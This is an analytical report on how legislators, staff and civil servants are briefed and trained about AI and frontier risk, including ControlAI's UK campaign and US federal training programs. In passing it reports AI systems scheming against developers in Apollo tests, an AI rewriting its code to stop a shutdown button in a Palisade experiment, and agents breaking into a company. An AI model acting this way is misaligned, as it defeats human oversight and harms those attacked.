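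In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that developers would probably soon build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. He wrote that they "grow" modern systems by training them on data and don't understand how the resulting systems work. He concluded that they would lose control of smarter-than-human AI if they built it with anything like current knowledge, and that the most likely outcome would be human extinction. He didn't think the AI of 2023 posed such a threat.

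Bourgon wanted a government office that could license frontier AI development. In the meantime, companies would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results. He also proposed a registry of advanced AI chips and a coalition of countries that would refuse to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Chips were central to his plan because developers need huge numbers of them, which makes them easier to monitor than software.

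Omaar (2023), in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, objected to the language of "God-like AI" and compared it with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But she thought policymakers would have to take seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Some experts warned of it, others thought the danger imaginary, and policymakers couldn't know which group was right. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to define AGI, develop tests for it, and prepare a plan in case anyone built it.

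Both wanted governments to test AI systems or have someone else test them, but they disagreed about what to do before the evidence was available. Omaar's institute would issue a warning once AGI had arrived. If Bourgon was right that loss of control would probably follow soon after smarter-than-human AI became possible, there might be little time to act on that warning. If he was wrong, his restrictions would delay useful technology and give governments a great deal of power over computing for no good reason.

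Omaar's comparison with the collider isn't very reassuring, because physicists could check the black-hole fear against well-tested theories, whereas she called research on AI safety "nascent". Bourgon also gave too little support for his certainty. Developers don't understand their systems, which is a reason to worry about losing control, but it doesn't establish that they *will* lose it. Senators could have seen more easily how far apart the two were if each had given a numerical estimate of the risk.

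Schumer told reporters afterwards that the panelists had taken a calmer approach than others who warn about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) gives as the first point of agreement that AI promised great benefits but posed "both immediate and long-term risks" if left unchecked. Few people would guess from this that one participant had just predicted human extinction. The prediction is public because the organisers asked participants for statements of up to five pages (*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, 2023) and Schumer's office put them online.

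The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, published by the four senators in May 2024, lists "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that led them to form the group, along with jobs, existing laws and national security. By their own account, they had this concern from the start, and Schumer had put doomsday scenarios on his original list of topics, so the roadmap doesn't show that the eighth forum changed their minds. Mentioning the threat also doesn't commit anyone to licences, a chip registry or Omaar's institute.

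Fortune (2023) praised the forums as a rare case of bipartisan agreement. But agreeing that AI has benefits and risks is easier than agreeing on a bill, and Schumer himself called comprehensive legislation "exceedingly ambitious".

### Smaller meetings

On April 16, 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives, academics and policy experts. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Rep. Dave Min's website, describes a wide range of questions from members. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons asked about fake pornography, and John McGuire feared that an AI model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill. Eric Burlison asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

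Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work. Crane could then have asked what evidence would change Atkinson's mind. A member who knew a little more about safety testing might also have asked whether existing tests could provide that evidence.

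Many of the members also brought up Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it appeared able to break into major institutions, so they had heard of at least one frontier AI risk. Their comments show what worried them, but it is unclear whether the roundtable improved their understanding.

Some members spend much longer with experts. The Aspen Institute, a think tank, invited 21 House members to a conference on AI in Málaga and Seville in May 2025, according to travel papers that the House Committee on Ethics (2025) approved. The agenda had five roundtables on global competition, jobs, cybersecurity, energy and military power, totaling just over nine hours. Members could also talk to speakers individually for up to two hours each afternoon.

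None of the five roundtables was about loss of control, but the two-hour one on cybersecurity covered AI-assisted hacking and attacks on critical infrastructure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was also due to speak for an hour on the "Software Singularity", which usually means AI rapidly speeding up its own development. So the members who went may have heard as much about frontier AI as staffers do at Stanford, though partly from someone whose company they might have to regulate.

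### Is it better to learn in private?

Politicians have good reason to avoid asking basic questions in public. A member who asks on camera what a "model" is may see the clip in an opponent's advertisement. Anna Eshoo, then co-chair of the congressional AI Caucus, called the caucus a "safe place" where "there isn't a bad or silly question", TRT World reported. Experts can also speak more freely in private. A company's scientist might admit doubts about a safety test that she would not want reported.

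But bad answers are also more likely to go unchallenged in a private briefing. If a lobbyist tells 20 members that safety testing would take two years and nobody in the room knows that's wrong, outsiders can't correct him. Kenneth Lowande, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, told the same reporters that members already have interest groups and lobbyists "banging down their door to give them briefings". A public session, where opponents can reply, protects a member who hears from these groups every week better than another private one does.

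Privacy may also matter less than members think. Crane asked his question about destruction at a meeting where someone was taking notes for publication, and his colleague Maxwell Frost said at the same meeting that he had no faith in Congress to adopt sensible guardrails. But members who expect to be quoted may be more willing to voice a fear than to admit they don't know what a word means.

Organisers can keep discussions private and still make other parts of a briefing public. Schumer's forums were closed, but the experts' written statements were public. Aspen's agenda, speakers and funder became public under the House's travel rules, while members still had 90 minutes on the last day to talk among themselves. A future organiser could publish all of this material, along with the questions that members asked, without their names. Critics could then check the experts' claims, and teachers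 would learn what members find confusing.

### Learning by using chatbots

Congress also lets its members and staff learn about AI by using it. The House began to set rules for this in 2024, after about 150 chiefs of staff attended a private meeting with AI experts, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. In its principles, the House called "ongoing education and upskilling" of members and staff essential, CDO Magazine reported. It has since introduced the in-house courses on using AI in legislative and office work.

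Under current House guidance, staff may not give a chatbot constituents' information, create deepfakes, use AI to make personnel decisions or let it finalise legislation. But most of the more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers The Washington Post interviewed for its August 2026 article said they didn't know the rules. A former senior Republican aide said of his office, "We just had a free-for-all." Nobody the newspaper asked could name a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined a staffer for breaking the rules.

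Reporters chose whom to call rather than running a survey, and people with something embarrassing to say may have been keener to talk or more likely to be quoted. Still, the finding is a bad sign for the in-house training. The rules on chatbots are short and apply to work that many staffers do every day, so they should be much easier to teach than how to judge a safety test for frontier models.

Staffers do learn some things from daily use. Several told the newspaper that chatbots occasionally invent bills that don't exist. Sydney Broome, a 22-year-old press secretary, uses Claude to find reporters' contact details but won't let it write to them. Senator Tommy Tuberville said talking to ChatGPT was like talking to an expert, except that "you don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct".

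They don't always act on it, though. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of a defense amendment, leaving the words "Claude responded" in the first line. Luna replied that most staff use AI, but the aide should still have read the text before using it.

The House's tools may even mislead staff about how AI behaves. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and roughly half were in use by August 2026. Microsoft designed the House's Copilot to refuse requests to criticise politicians or parties. A staffer who sees it refuse every time might conclude that developers can reliably prevent an AI model from doing things they prohibit. But refusing to write an attack ad is a much easier test than resisting a skilled user who disguises a request for help with a cyberattack.

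Senator Elissa Slotkin's office uses AI and requires staff to take training in it. Staff may not use AI to produce final speeches or public remarks, and they face unannounced spot checks. These checks could give her evidence of whether staff behave differently after the training, which attendance records can't provide.

Senate staff can't officially learn about agents this way. The sergeant at arms, who oversees the chamber's cybersecurity, bars AI platforms from independently accessing Senate drives, email or shared folders, according to NPR. A Senate staffer said officials were vetting more advanced tools for particular uses, but gave no timetable. House staff may use tools from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for specified purposes.

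Daniel Schuman, who runs the American Governance Institute, a think tank, agreed that tools that could leak data were a significant risk, but he thought incentives explained more of the delay. The sergeant at arms will take the blame if something goes wrong, and so has a reason to say no. Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress called the security concerns a pretext, since large companies with sensitive customer data already use such tools.

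The Senate needn't accept a risk just because large companies do, especially since foreign governments have strong reasons to want its email. But it could teach staff about agents without exposing any of its data. An instructor could run an agent on a separate computer containing invented letters and bills, give it a task, and have staffers record each step they hadn't expected. They would see for themselves why it matters which files and accounts an agent can access, a question that is also central to debates about loss of control.

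### State legislators

Most of the Washington courses don't admit state legislators, though FAI's Maryland fellow is an exception. Princeton's precepts and Georgetown's course are for congressional and federal agency staff, and Meridian admits only those groups and diplomats. Stanford HAI also teaches government leaders and civil servants about particular uses of AI, but its congressional boot camp is closed to state officials.

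Many state legislators also have less staff help than members of Congress. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and told The Washington Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research, speeches and writing legislation. Many state legislatures have no rules on AI use. A legislator in her position could ask a chatbot to explain a bill that regulates the company that makes the chatbot.

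She could hardly leave for six weeks of classes in Washington either. A course for state legislators would have to be short, take place online or near the state capitol, and start from a bill they might vote on. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves legislators and staff in every state, would be a natural host. States often consider similar AI bills, so one lesson on reading a frontier developer's safety report could be useful in dozens of states.

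## What happens when advocacy groups brief lawmakers on extinction risk?

Advocacy groups usually meet lawmakers one office at a time, for less than an hour. Their briefings deal directly with frontier AI risk, which most courses only touch on, and end with a request. The best-documented briefings are by ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence because it might escape human control and wipe out humanity. By May 2026, 125 British lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement, although people in Parliament had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The campaign clearly persuaded many of them to take a public position, but it is much less clear how well they understand the risk.

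### From a cold email to a signature

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, first looked for those with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she started emailing others too. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she advises campaigners to keep following up when they get no reply and to end each meeting by asking who else might be interested.

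A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez often uses a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She shows the lawmaker the list of names, because a campaigner's own word would carry little weight. To explain their worry, she argues, as Malo Bourgon did at the 2023 Senate forum, that developers don't really understand the systems they train. She adds that companies are making these systems more and more autonomous.

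She also describes tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models schemed against their developers. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show they are safe before the public uses them. To show that voters care, she brings newspaper articles and a YouGov poll in which 87 percent wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

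After explaining the threat, García Martínez asks lawmakers to sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. Signers agree that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security" and call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. ControlAI hopes they will then speak publicly and use debates, questions and amendments in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted her explanation to ask about next steps: "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now brings up those steps earlier.

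This approach avoids several points where training can fail. Dana, the imaginary staffer, had to remember her lessons for months and then persuade her boss. ControlAI briefs lawmakers directly and asks them to act while they still remember the briefing, though a lawmaker who acts that quickly may not have understood much.

### Who attended, and what surprised them

García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent. The Washington courses, by contrast, mainly teach staff.

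She says parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to do so. Someone who thinks a programmer wrote the behavior will expect the company to fix it by deleting a few lines of code, and may see little need for a law.

In her 2025 account, García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. A staffer told her ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous.

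García Martínez was surprised too. She had expected meetings to feel quite different depending on the party, but a lawmaker's background, such as computer science or work on environmental problems, mattered more.

These are one campaigner's impressions rather than test results. They could still help course designers, because they describe specific mistaken beliefs that a teacher could ask about before and after a session.

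### How successful was the UK campaign?

In a May 2026 assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user lgonza and a co-author described ControlAI's campaign as among the fastest and most resource-efficient they had found in recent British political history. By their count, it had 125 signatories after more than 160 meetings, with about three full-time staff briefing UK politicians. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who had not signed before a meeting did so afterward.

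The assessment discloses a conflict of interest. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. Because the assessment recommends giving ControlAI more money, its comparisons deserve extra scrutiny.

The campaign's apparent speed depends on when it started. The assessment dates the start to December 2024, which gives 125 signatories in 16 months, or about eight a month. But García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024 and the start of systematic briefing to November, which is also the date on ControlAI's UK page. Counting from September lowers the rate to between six and seven a month.

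The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Several are poor matches. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors, and Results UK, an advocacy charity, counted memberships of parliamentary groups. In four of the eight, MPs put their names to a particular position. The table below uses the assessment's figures but counts only MPs, who were about 46 of ControlAI's 125 signatories.

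| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on the EU) | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature law) | 192 | 66 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16–20 | 2.3–2.9 | about 3 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | about 50 | 36 | 1.4 | 0.5–2, informal |

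On this measure, ControlAI did about as well as Zero Hour, which had somewhat fewer staff, and much worse than the two fastest campaigns. According to the paper, ControlAI had a harder job because climate change and the EU were familiar subjects with organised supporters, while few people in Parliament had heard of superintelligence. The Big Ask also used an early day motion, a list that MPs can easily sign. These are good points, and the measure is a little harsh because it leaves out peers, who can also debate and amend bills. ControlAI's results look impressive for a new cause, but they don't clearly beat those of older ones.

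The number of signatories grew quickly in 2025 and more slowly after that, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". There were probably about 23 in May 2025, when a third of the 70 or so parliamentarians she had briefed had signed. The total passed 100 that December, according to Geo News' *AI regulations gain support from over 100 UK parliamentarians*, which means about 11 new names a month. From December to May 2026, the campaign added only about five a month. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the total at "more than 125".

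ControlAI may have run out of lawmakers who are easy to persuade, or it may have moved on to its more demanding request for a ban. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill prohibiting superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

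### The United States, Canada and Germany

ControlAI has since taken the method to other countries. Andrea Miotti (2026), its founder, reported that by March 2026 it had briefed more than 90 US congressional offices and 279 lawmakers across all countries. In Canada and Germany, where it had one employee per country, the combined number of lawmakers briefed rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months.

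Two months later, lgonza and the co-author wrote that the Canadian employee alone had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. In the same length of time, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in the 90 or so offices. ControlAI now claims on its US page that it has briefed members and staff more than 100 times since mid-2025, and that constituents have sent 195,000 messages to their representatives.

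All of these figures measure attendance or activity. Miotti says the Canadian work also led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. The witnesses he lists include himself, Bourgon and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, another group worried about advanced AI. Canadian lawmakers heard the case for extinction risk, but if most of the other witnesses held similar views, the lawmakers had little chance to hear experts debate it.

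### What does a signature show?

García Martínez calls a public stance "a tangible, verifiable signal" that lawmakers understand the issue and care about it. She writes that parliamentarians are usually polite and won't tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time. A signature is therefore better evidence than a high rating on a feedback form. Signing counts as behavior, the third of Kirkpatrick's levels for evaluating training. But lawmakers can sign without having learned much, and ControlAI's figures don't measure learning.

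Supporters sign by sending a short email, and ControlAI then displays their names and photographs on its website. The first supporters risked looking foolish, but new ones face much less risk because more than 100 colleagues, including a former AI minister, have already signed. So the early signatures are probably better evidence of conviction than the recent ones.

Signers also don't have to believe that AI could cause extinction. The statement begins with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called this risk a global priority, which is true however large the risk is. It ends with a request that the government keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. An MP who mainly worries about deepfakes or cyberattacks could sign it in good conscience.

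ControlAI approached lawmakers widely, but its 48.5 percent rate covers only those who agreed to meet. Lawmakers already uneasy about AI are more likely to give 45 minutes to a group called ControlAI. The rate also rose from about a third in May 2025 to nearly 50 percent a year later. García Martínez may have got better at explaining the subject, but by then supporters were also introducing her to colleagues, who were probably more sympathetic than lawmakers who answered a cold email.

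Many signatories had no briefing before they signed. If all of the roughly 160 meetings had been with politicians who had not yet signed, a 48.5 percent signing rate would account for about 78 of the 125 signatories. The other 47, more than a third, would have signed before a meeting or without one. The real number is probably higher, because some meetings were follow-ups or only with staff. The assessment attributes five to ten signatories to emails from constituents, so most of the others probably heard about the campaign from colleagues or ControlAI's messages.

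Using signatures to measure understanding also misclassifies people who understand the argument but disagree with it. A lawmaker who follows the argument and concludes that existing laws are enough won't sign, while one who trusts the famous names on the list may sign.

García Martínez wants supporters to be able to explain their position. She gives them memorable phrases, such as "AI is grown, not built", because constituents and journalists will ask why they signed and they will have to answer in their own words.

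Some lawmakers can explain how AI could become dangerous. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath explains that companies speed up because their competitors do, and that an arms race could leave governments unable to control their own military systems. He also relies heavily on warnings from others, including the head of MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency.

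Luciana Berger, a peer who campaigns with ControlAI, told Ahmed that companies were racing towards superintelligence despite acknowledging that it could threaten humanity's existence. That fairly describes what several of their leaders have said, but someone could repeat it without knowing why such a system might escape control. Both peers are also unusually active on the subject, so they are a poor guide to what the average signer knows.

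ControlAI could find out what lawmakers learn from its briefings by asking each of them, a few months later, to explain why developers might lose control of an AI system and to give the best objection to that argument. It would need to include the lawmakers who declined to sign.

### What do the briefings leave out?

García Martínez urges campaigners to be honest about how certain they are and admit when a question is outside their expertise. Yet she writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably", as if experts had settled the matter. Bourgon would probably agree with her, but Hodan Omaar, who sent a statement to the same forum, would not. A lawmaker who heard only one of them might not realise the claim is disputed.

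Apollo Research tested models in artificial situations where scheming would help them reach a goal the researchers had given them. The results are good evidence that models can scheme, but the tests didn't measure how often models do so in ordinary use. Lawmakers need to know both when deciding whether to restrict a technology.

Volunteers who brief American congressional offices select their facts in a similar way. *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, by Torres, contains a four-page handout for staff and a one-page *Cheat sheet* for the briefer. The cheat sheet lists six "key stats to drop", including a poll in which 97 percent of Americans agreed that AI needs rules and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe for civilisation. All six support the case for action, and the list includes no lower estimates from experts who disagree.

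The handout, *AI Safety Briefing*, also describes an experiment by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. In the experiment, an AI controlling a robot changed its own code to stop a person from pressing the off button. A live demonstration would be most useful if staff could see the AI's instructions, change them, and rerun the test several times.

ControlAI defends its one-sided briefings by arguing that lawmakers already hear the other side. Several lawmakers told García Martínez that technology companies often lobby them about the benefits of AI and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. The assessment also found that the industry had far more access to ministers. But lawmakers could hear regularly from both campaigners and company lobbyists promoting economic growth and still not hear from independent experts who think superintelligence is decades away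 or controllable.

### Debates, amendments and bills

Besides signatures, the campaign's results also include two House of Lords debates in January 2026 in which peers raised the threat of superintelligence. One of the debates was specifically about an international moratorium.

On March 18, Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that it could be the first law anywhere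 to define superintelligence.

NC12 is good evidence that the campaign changed what some MPs did. MPs tabled it four months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so that incident can't have prompted it. But tabling an amendment is much easier than passing one. The House had not considered NC12 by early May, and the government later rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Lord Clement-Jones, another ControlAI supporter, has since proposed a similar amendment in the Lords, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports.

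Sobel went further on September 8 and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted this one too. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the relevant human authorities. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for November 13. The bill is unlikely to become law because it comes from an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills very rarely succeed, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

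It is harder to say how much the briefings contributed to this bill, because by September lawmakers had read about AI systems attacking real companies over the summer. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, gives outside events much of the credit for the change in mood. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he writes that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who warned that AI could kill everyone, "caused lawmakers the world over to wake up". The campaign probably mattered because, when MPs became alarmed, it already had a finished bill and a list of colleagues who might support it.

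In late September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in the United States to ban superintelligence. Both went to committees, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Miotti says ControlAI had shared a draft bill with congressional offices from both parties. The two politicians may have learned from ControlAI, but their bills go well beyond its draft. Casar's would pause the development of all models above a certain level of computing power until a new government department had written safety rules. ControlAI's draft would have let other AI development continue.

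### Meetings without a signature

Akash Wasil, an earlier campaigner, used a much stricter test of success. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, covers the 50 to 70 meetings he had with congressional staffers in May and June 2023, when he was working at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He talked about global security risks from AI and his ideas for licensing frontier models, but didn't ask anyone to sign anything.

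Most staffers were friendly and curious. They asked basic questions, such as how a large language model differs from other AI. Many seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it themselves and were glad someone else was. In about 10 percent of offices, staff said their boss was thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Wasil judged that only about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, both cared a lot about extinction risk and could help advance a bill.

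That is 6 to 8 percent of his meetings, compared with the 48.5 percent of politicians who signed ControlAI's statement after meeting the group. The figures measure different things, since many of ControlAI's signers may have done nothing further. A closer British equivalent would be the 11 MPs who co-sponsored NC12. Even if all 11 had signed the statement, they would make up only about a quarter of the MPs who signed it.

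Wasil thought most of the value of his trip came from finding those four people. One commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, was more skeptical about the rest and wrote that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. Wasil also warned that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, so he gave more weight to those who introduced him to colleagues or sent him their drafts.

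Many staffers asked him for a draft bill, and he regretted not having brought one. He later helped draft legislation for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that held open panels as well as private meetings. The group's *January 2024 House Briefing on Navigating AI's Future* included a call for Congress to legislate among its takeaways. A panel's audience can at least compare several experts' answers.

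Wasil's message was also milder than ControlAI's. He usually listed loss of control and superintelligence among other dangers, and rarely made them his main point. He later decided he should have emphasised them more, and thought policymakers had become more willing to hear about them.

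## What are civil servants and regulators taught about AI?

Governments have offered AI training to hundreds of thousands of civil servants, mostly on how to use or buy it. US law requires yearly training for some federal staff. The British Civil Service launched training for all its staff in October 2025, beginning with a 15-minute online module. The European Union requires public bodies that use AI to support their staff's AI literacy, but it weakened that duty in July 2026. Regulators who have to judge a developer's claim that a frontier model is safe need very different training.

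### The United States

The main U.S. federal law on AI training, the *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), or AI Training Act, is about purchasing. It covers executive-branch employees who manage programs, develop and test systems, award contracts, handle logistics or estimate costs. Officials who only enforce rules on companies aren't covered unless the head of their agency adds them, as agency heads can do for any other staff. The law excludes the Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, so it doesn't guarantee training for some of the officials closest to the gravest risks.

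The White House's Office of Management and Budget must provide the training at least once a year, together with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. The law lists six topics: how AI works, the basic features of AI systems, how AI can benefit the government, its risks, how to reduce those risks, and future trends. Discrimination and privacy are the only risks it names. The law doesn't require teaching about frontier AI risk, but a teacher could bring it up under future trends, which must include trends in national security.

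The law requires officials to measure participation and collect feedback, but it does not require them to test what participants learned. It expires in October 2032.

It makes sense to start by training the officials who buy AI systems. A contracting officer can ask a company how often its system fails, and buy a different one if the answer is poor, without waiting for Congress to pass a law on AI safety. But she needs to know enough about AI to recognise a poor answer.

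GSA ran its 2023 series from September 18 to 28 with Stanford HAI, which also teaches the congressional boot camp, according to CIO Council's *AI Training*. The sessions covered types of algorithm, how foundation models work, and "examples of risks that have occurred" (GSA, 2023). Real cases make a course concrete, but a course built on them would tend to leave out the worst harms that people fear from frontier AI, which had not happened in 2023.

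In 2024 GSA expanded the series to 21 sessions in three tracks. George Washington University Law School taught staff how to buy AI and manage the risks of doing so. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy taught leadership and policy, including how to draft an agency's AI rules. Stanford HAI's technical track explained AI in plain language and covered privacy, security and ways to reduce risk.

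GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) reports that more than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organisations registered for the series, and that average satisfaction was 92 percent. Partway through the series, GSA had put registrations at 12,000, 41 percent more than the year before, which implies about 8,500 in 2023. These figures are for registrations, not attendance. If people dropped out at the same rate as at the House's Staff Academy, only about 7,000 attended in 2024. The true number could be quite different, because people can easily sign up for a free webinar and then skip it.

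One participant praised a professor's humor and thought this kind of training should be mandatory for all contracting officers, but GSA published no evidence of what participants learned.

### Does the American series continue?

The university series has probably ended. GSA planned to give agencies recordings of the 2024 sessions, but there is no sign of a new edition in 2025 or 2026. In October 2026, GSA's *Events and training* page listed only one upcoming event, a hackathon for people who build AI agents. The page had also replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, much as the Foundation for American Innovation did with its fellowship. GSA may still run the series somewhere less visible, since past recordings are behind a login.

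The law still requires the government to provide some training every year. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, may now be meeting that duty with its *2026 AI Training*, a set of downloadable modules on the foundations of AI and its "responsible and effective use in government settings". Agencies load the modules into their own learning systems, and staff click through them without a professor to answer questions. The file names carry a date in August 2025, so the material may be more than a year old. Even so, it would comply with the AI Training Act, which requires an update only every two years, a long time in this field.

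Representative Nancy Mace introduced a bill in June 2025 that would put GSA in charge of the training, extend it to supervisors and managers, and update its topics. By May 2026 the bill had made no further progress, according to congress.wiki's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025*.

GSA's own recent events have been more about using and building AI. A half-day symposium in June was about speeding up adoption of generative AI, according to GSA's *AI Community of Practice*. In July, GSA began a nine-week course on AI agents that is much more demanding than the earlier webinars. Participants read textbook chapters and answer 10 to 20 multiple-choice questions before each weekly session, according to GSA's *Mastering Agentic AI Systems*. The instructor uses the wrong answers to decide which misconceptions to correct.

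Few courses for officials test what participants know, so this course's quiz is welcome. But participants take it before the session, so it measures what they learned from the book, not from the teacher. The three short quizzes during each session don't measure what they learned from the teacher either, because participants get credit for any answer, right or wrong.

The course teaches officials how to evaluate agents and make them reliable and safe. But it requires them to be comfortable reading technical material at the level of an intermediate software engineer, which excludes most of the lawyers and policy staff who write or enforce rules for AI.

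The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, ran six free online sessions for senior officials between April and July 2026. Each lasted three hours, for slightly more total class time than Stanford's boot camp. Partnership for Public Service (2025) lists sessions on strategy, workplace culture, governance and responsible leadership, and Partnership for Public Service's *AI Government Leadership Program Application* makes clear that the training is not technical. All the program's stated goals concern adopting AI. A session on governance could still include frontier AI risk, but an agency head could finish the program without hearing about it.

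### The United Kingdom

Britain's equivalent is One Big Thing, a yearly campaign to teach the whole Civil Service about a single subject. It is based on government policy rather than a law like the AI Training Act. The subject was data in 2023 and innovation in 2024. In June 2025 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, announced that the next subject would be AI and that all civil servants would get training (Markson, 2025, *All civil servants to get AI training*).

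The campaign, "AI for All", began that October. UK Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025) justified it with a finding that only 28 percent of civil servants felt confident using AI at work. The first part of the campaign takes 15 minutes and covers what AI is, how the government already uses it and why it matters to the participant's job, according to HMRC's *One Big Thing*, a page on the tax authority's training site. Civil servants were then supposed to look for ways to streamline their own work with AI.

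Earlier campaigns reached fewer than half of the people they were meant for. The Cabinet Office's *Evaluating One Big Thing 2023* reports that 42 percent of the Civil Service registered that year. In 2024, the Cabinet Office counted 161,152 people who completed the online class on innovation, or 39.2 percent of those in scope. A completion figure for AI for All is not readily available. If turnout was about the same, some 160,000 civil servants took the AI training and 250,000 did not. Even so, no classroom course could reach 160,000 people in a few months.

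The 28 percent figure measures confidence, which is a risky goal by itself. A civil servant who becomes more confident without learning anything may stop checking a chatbot's summary of a medical report. The 2023 campaign had the better goal of measurably raising knowledge and understanding of data as well as confidence. The Cabinet Office could measure knowledge of AI by asking staff ten questions before the training and ten different ones a few months later. It could also give the questions to staff who hadn't taken the training yet, to check whether scores rose simply because everyone was getting used to chatbots.

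After the 2024 campaign, the Civil Service shared more than 2,400 case studies of changes that teams had made, according to *The theme for One Big Thing 2025 is AI for All* (UK Civil Service, 2025). These at least describe what people did at work, but there is about one for every 67 participants, and teams presumably submitted the changes they were proud of.

Parliament's spending watchdogs have been more worried about a shortage of specialists. In March 2024 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that 70 percent of the government bodies answering its survey saw skills as a barrier to using AI. A year later the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs, found that about half of the digital and data jobs the Civil Service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. A 15-minute course for everyone does little about either problem, because it can't train data scientists.

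### The European Union

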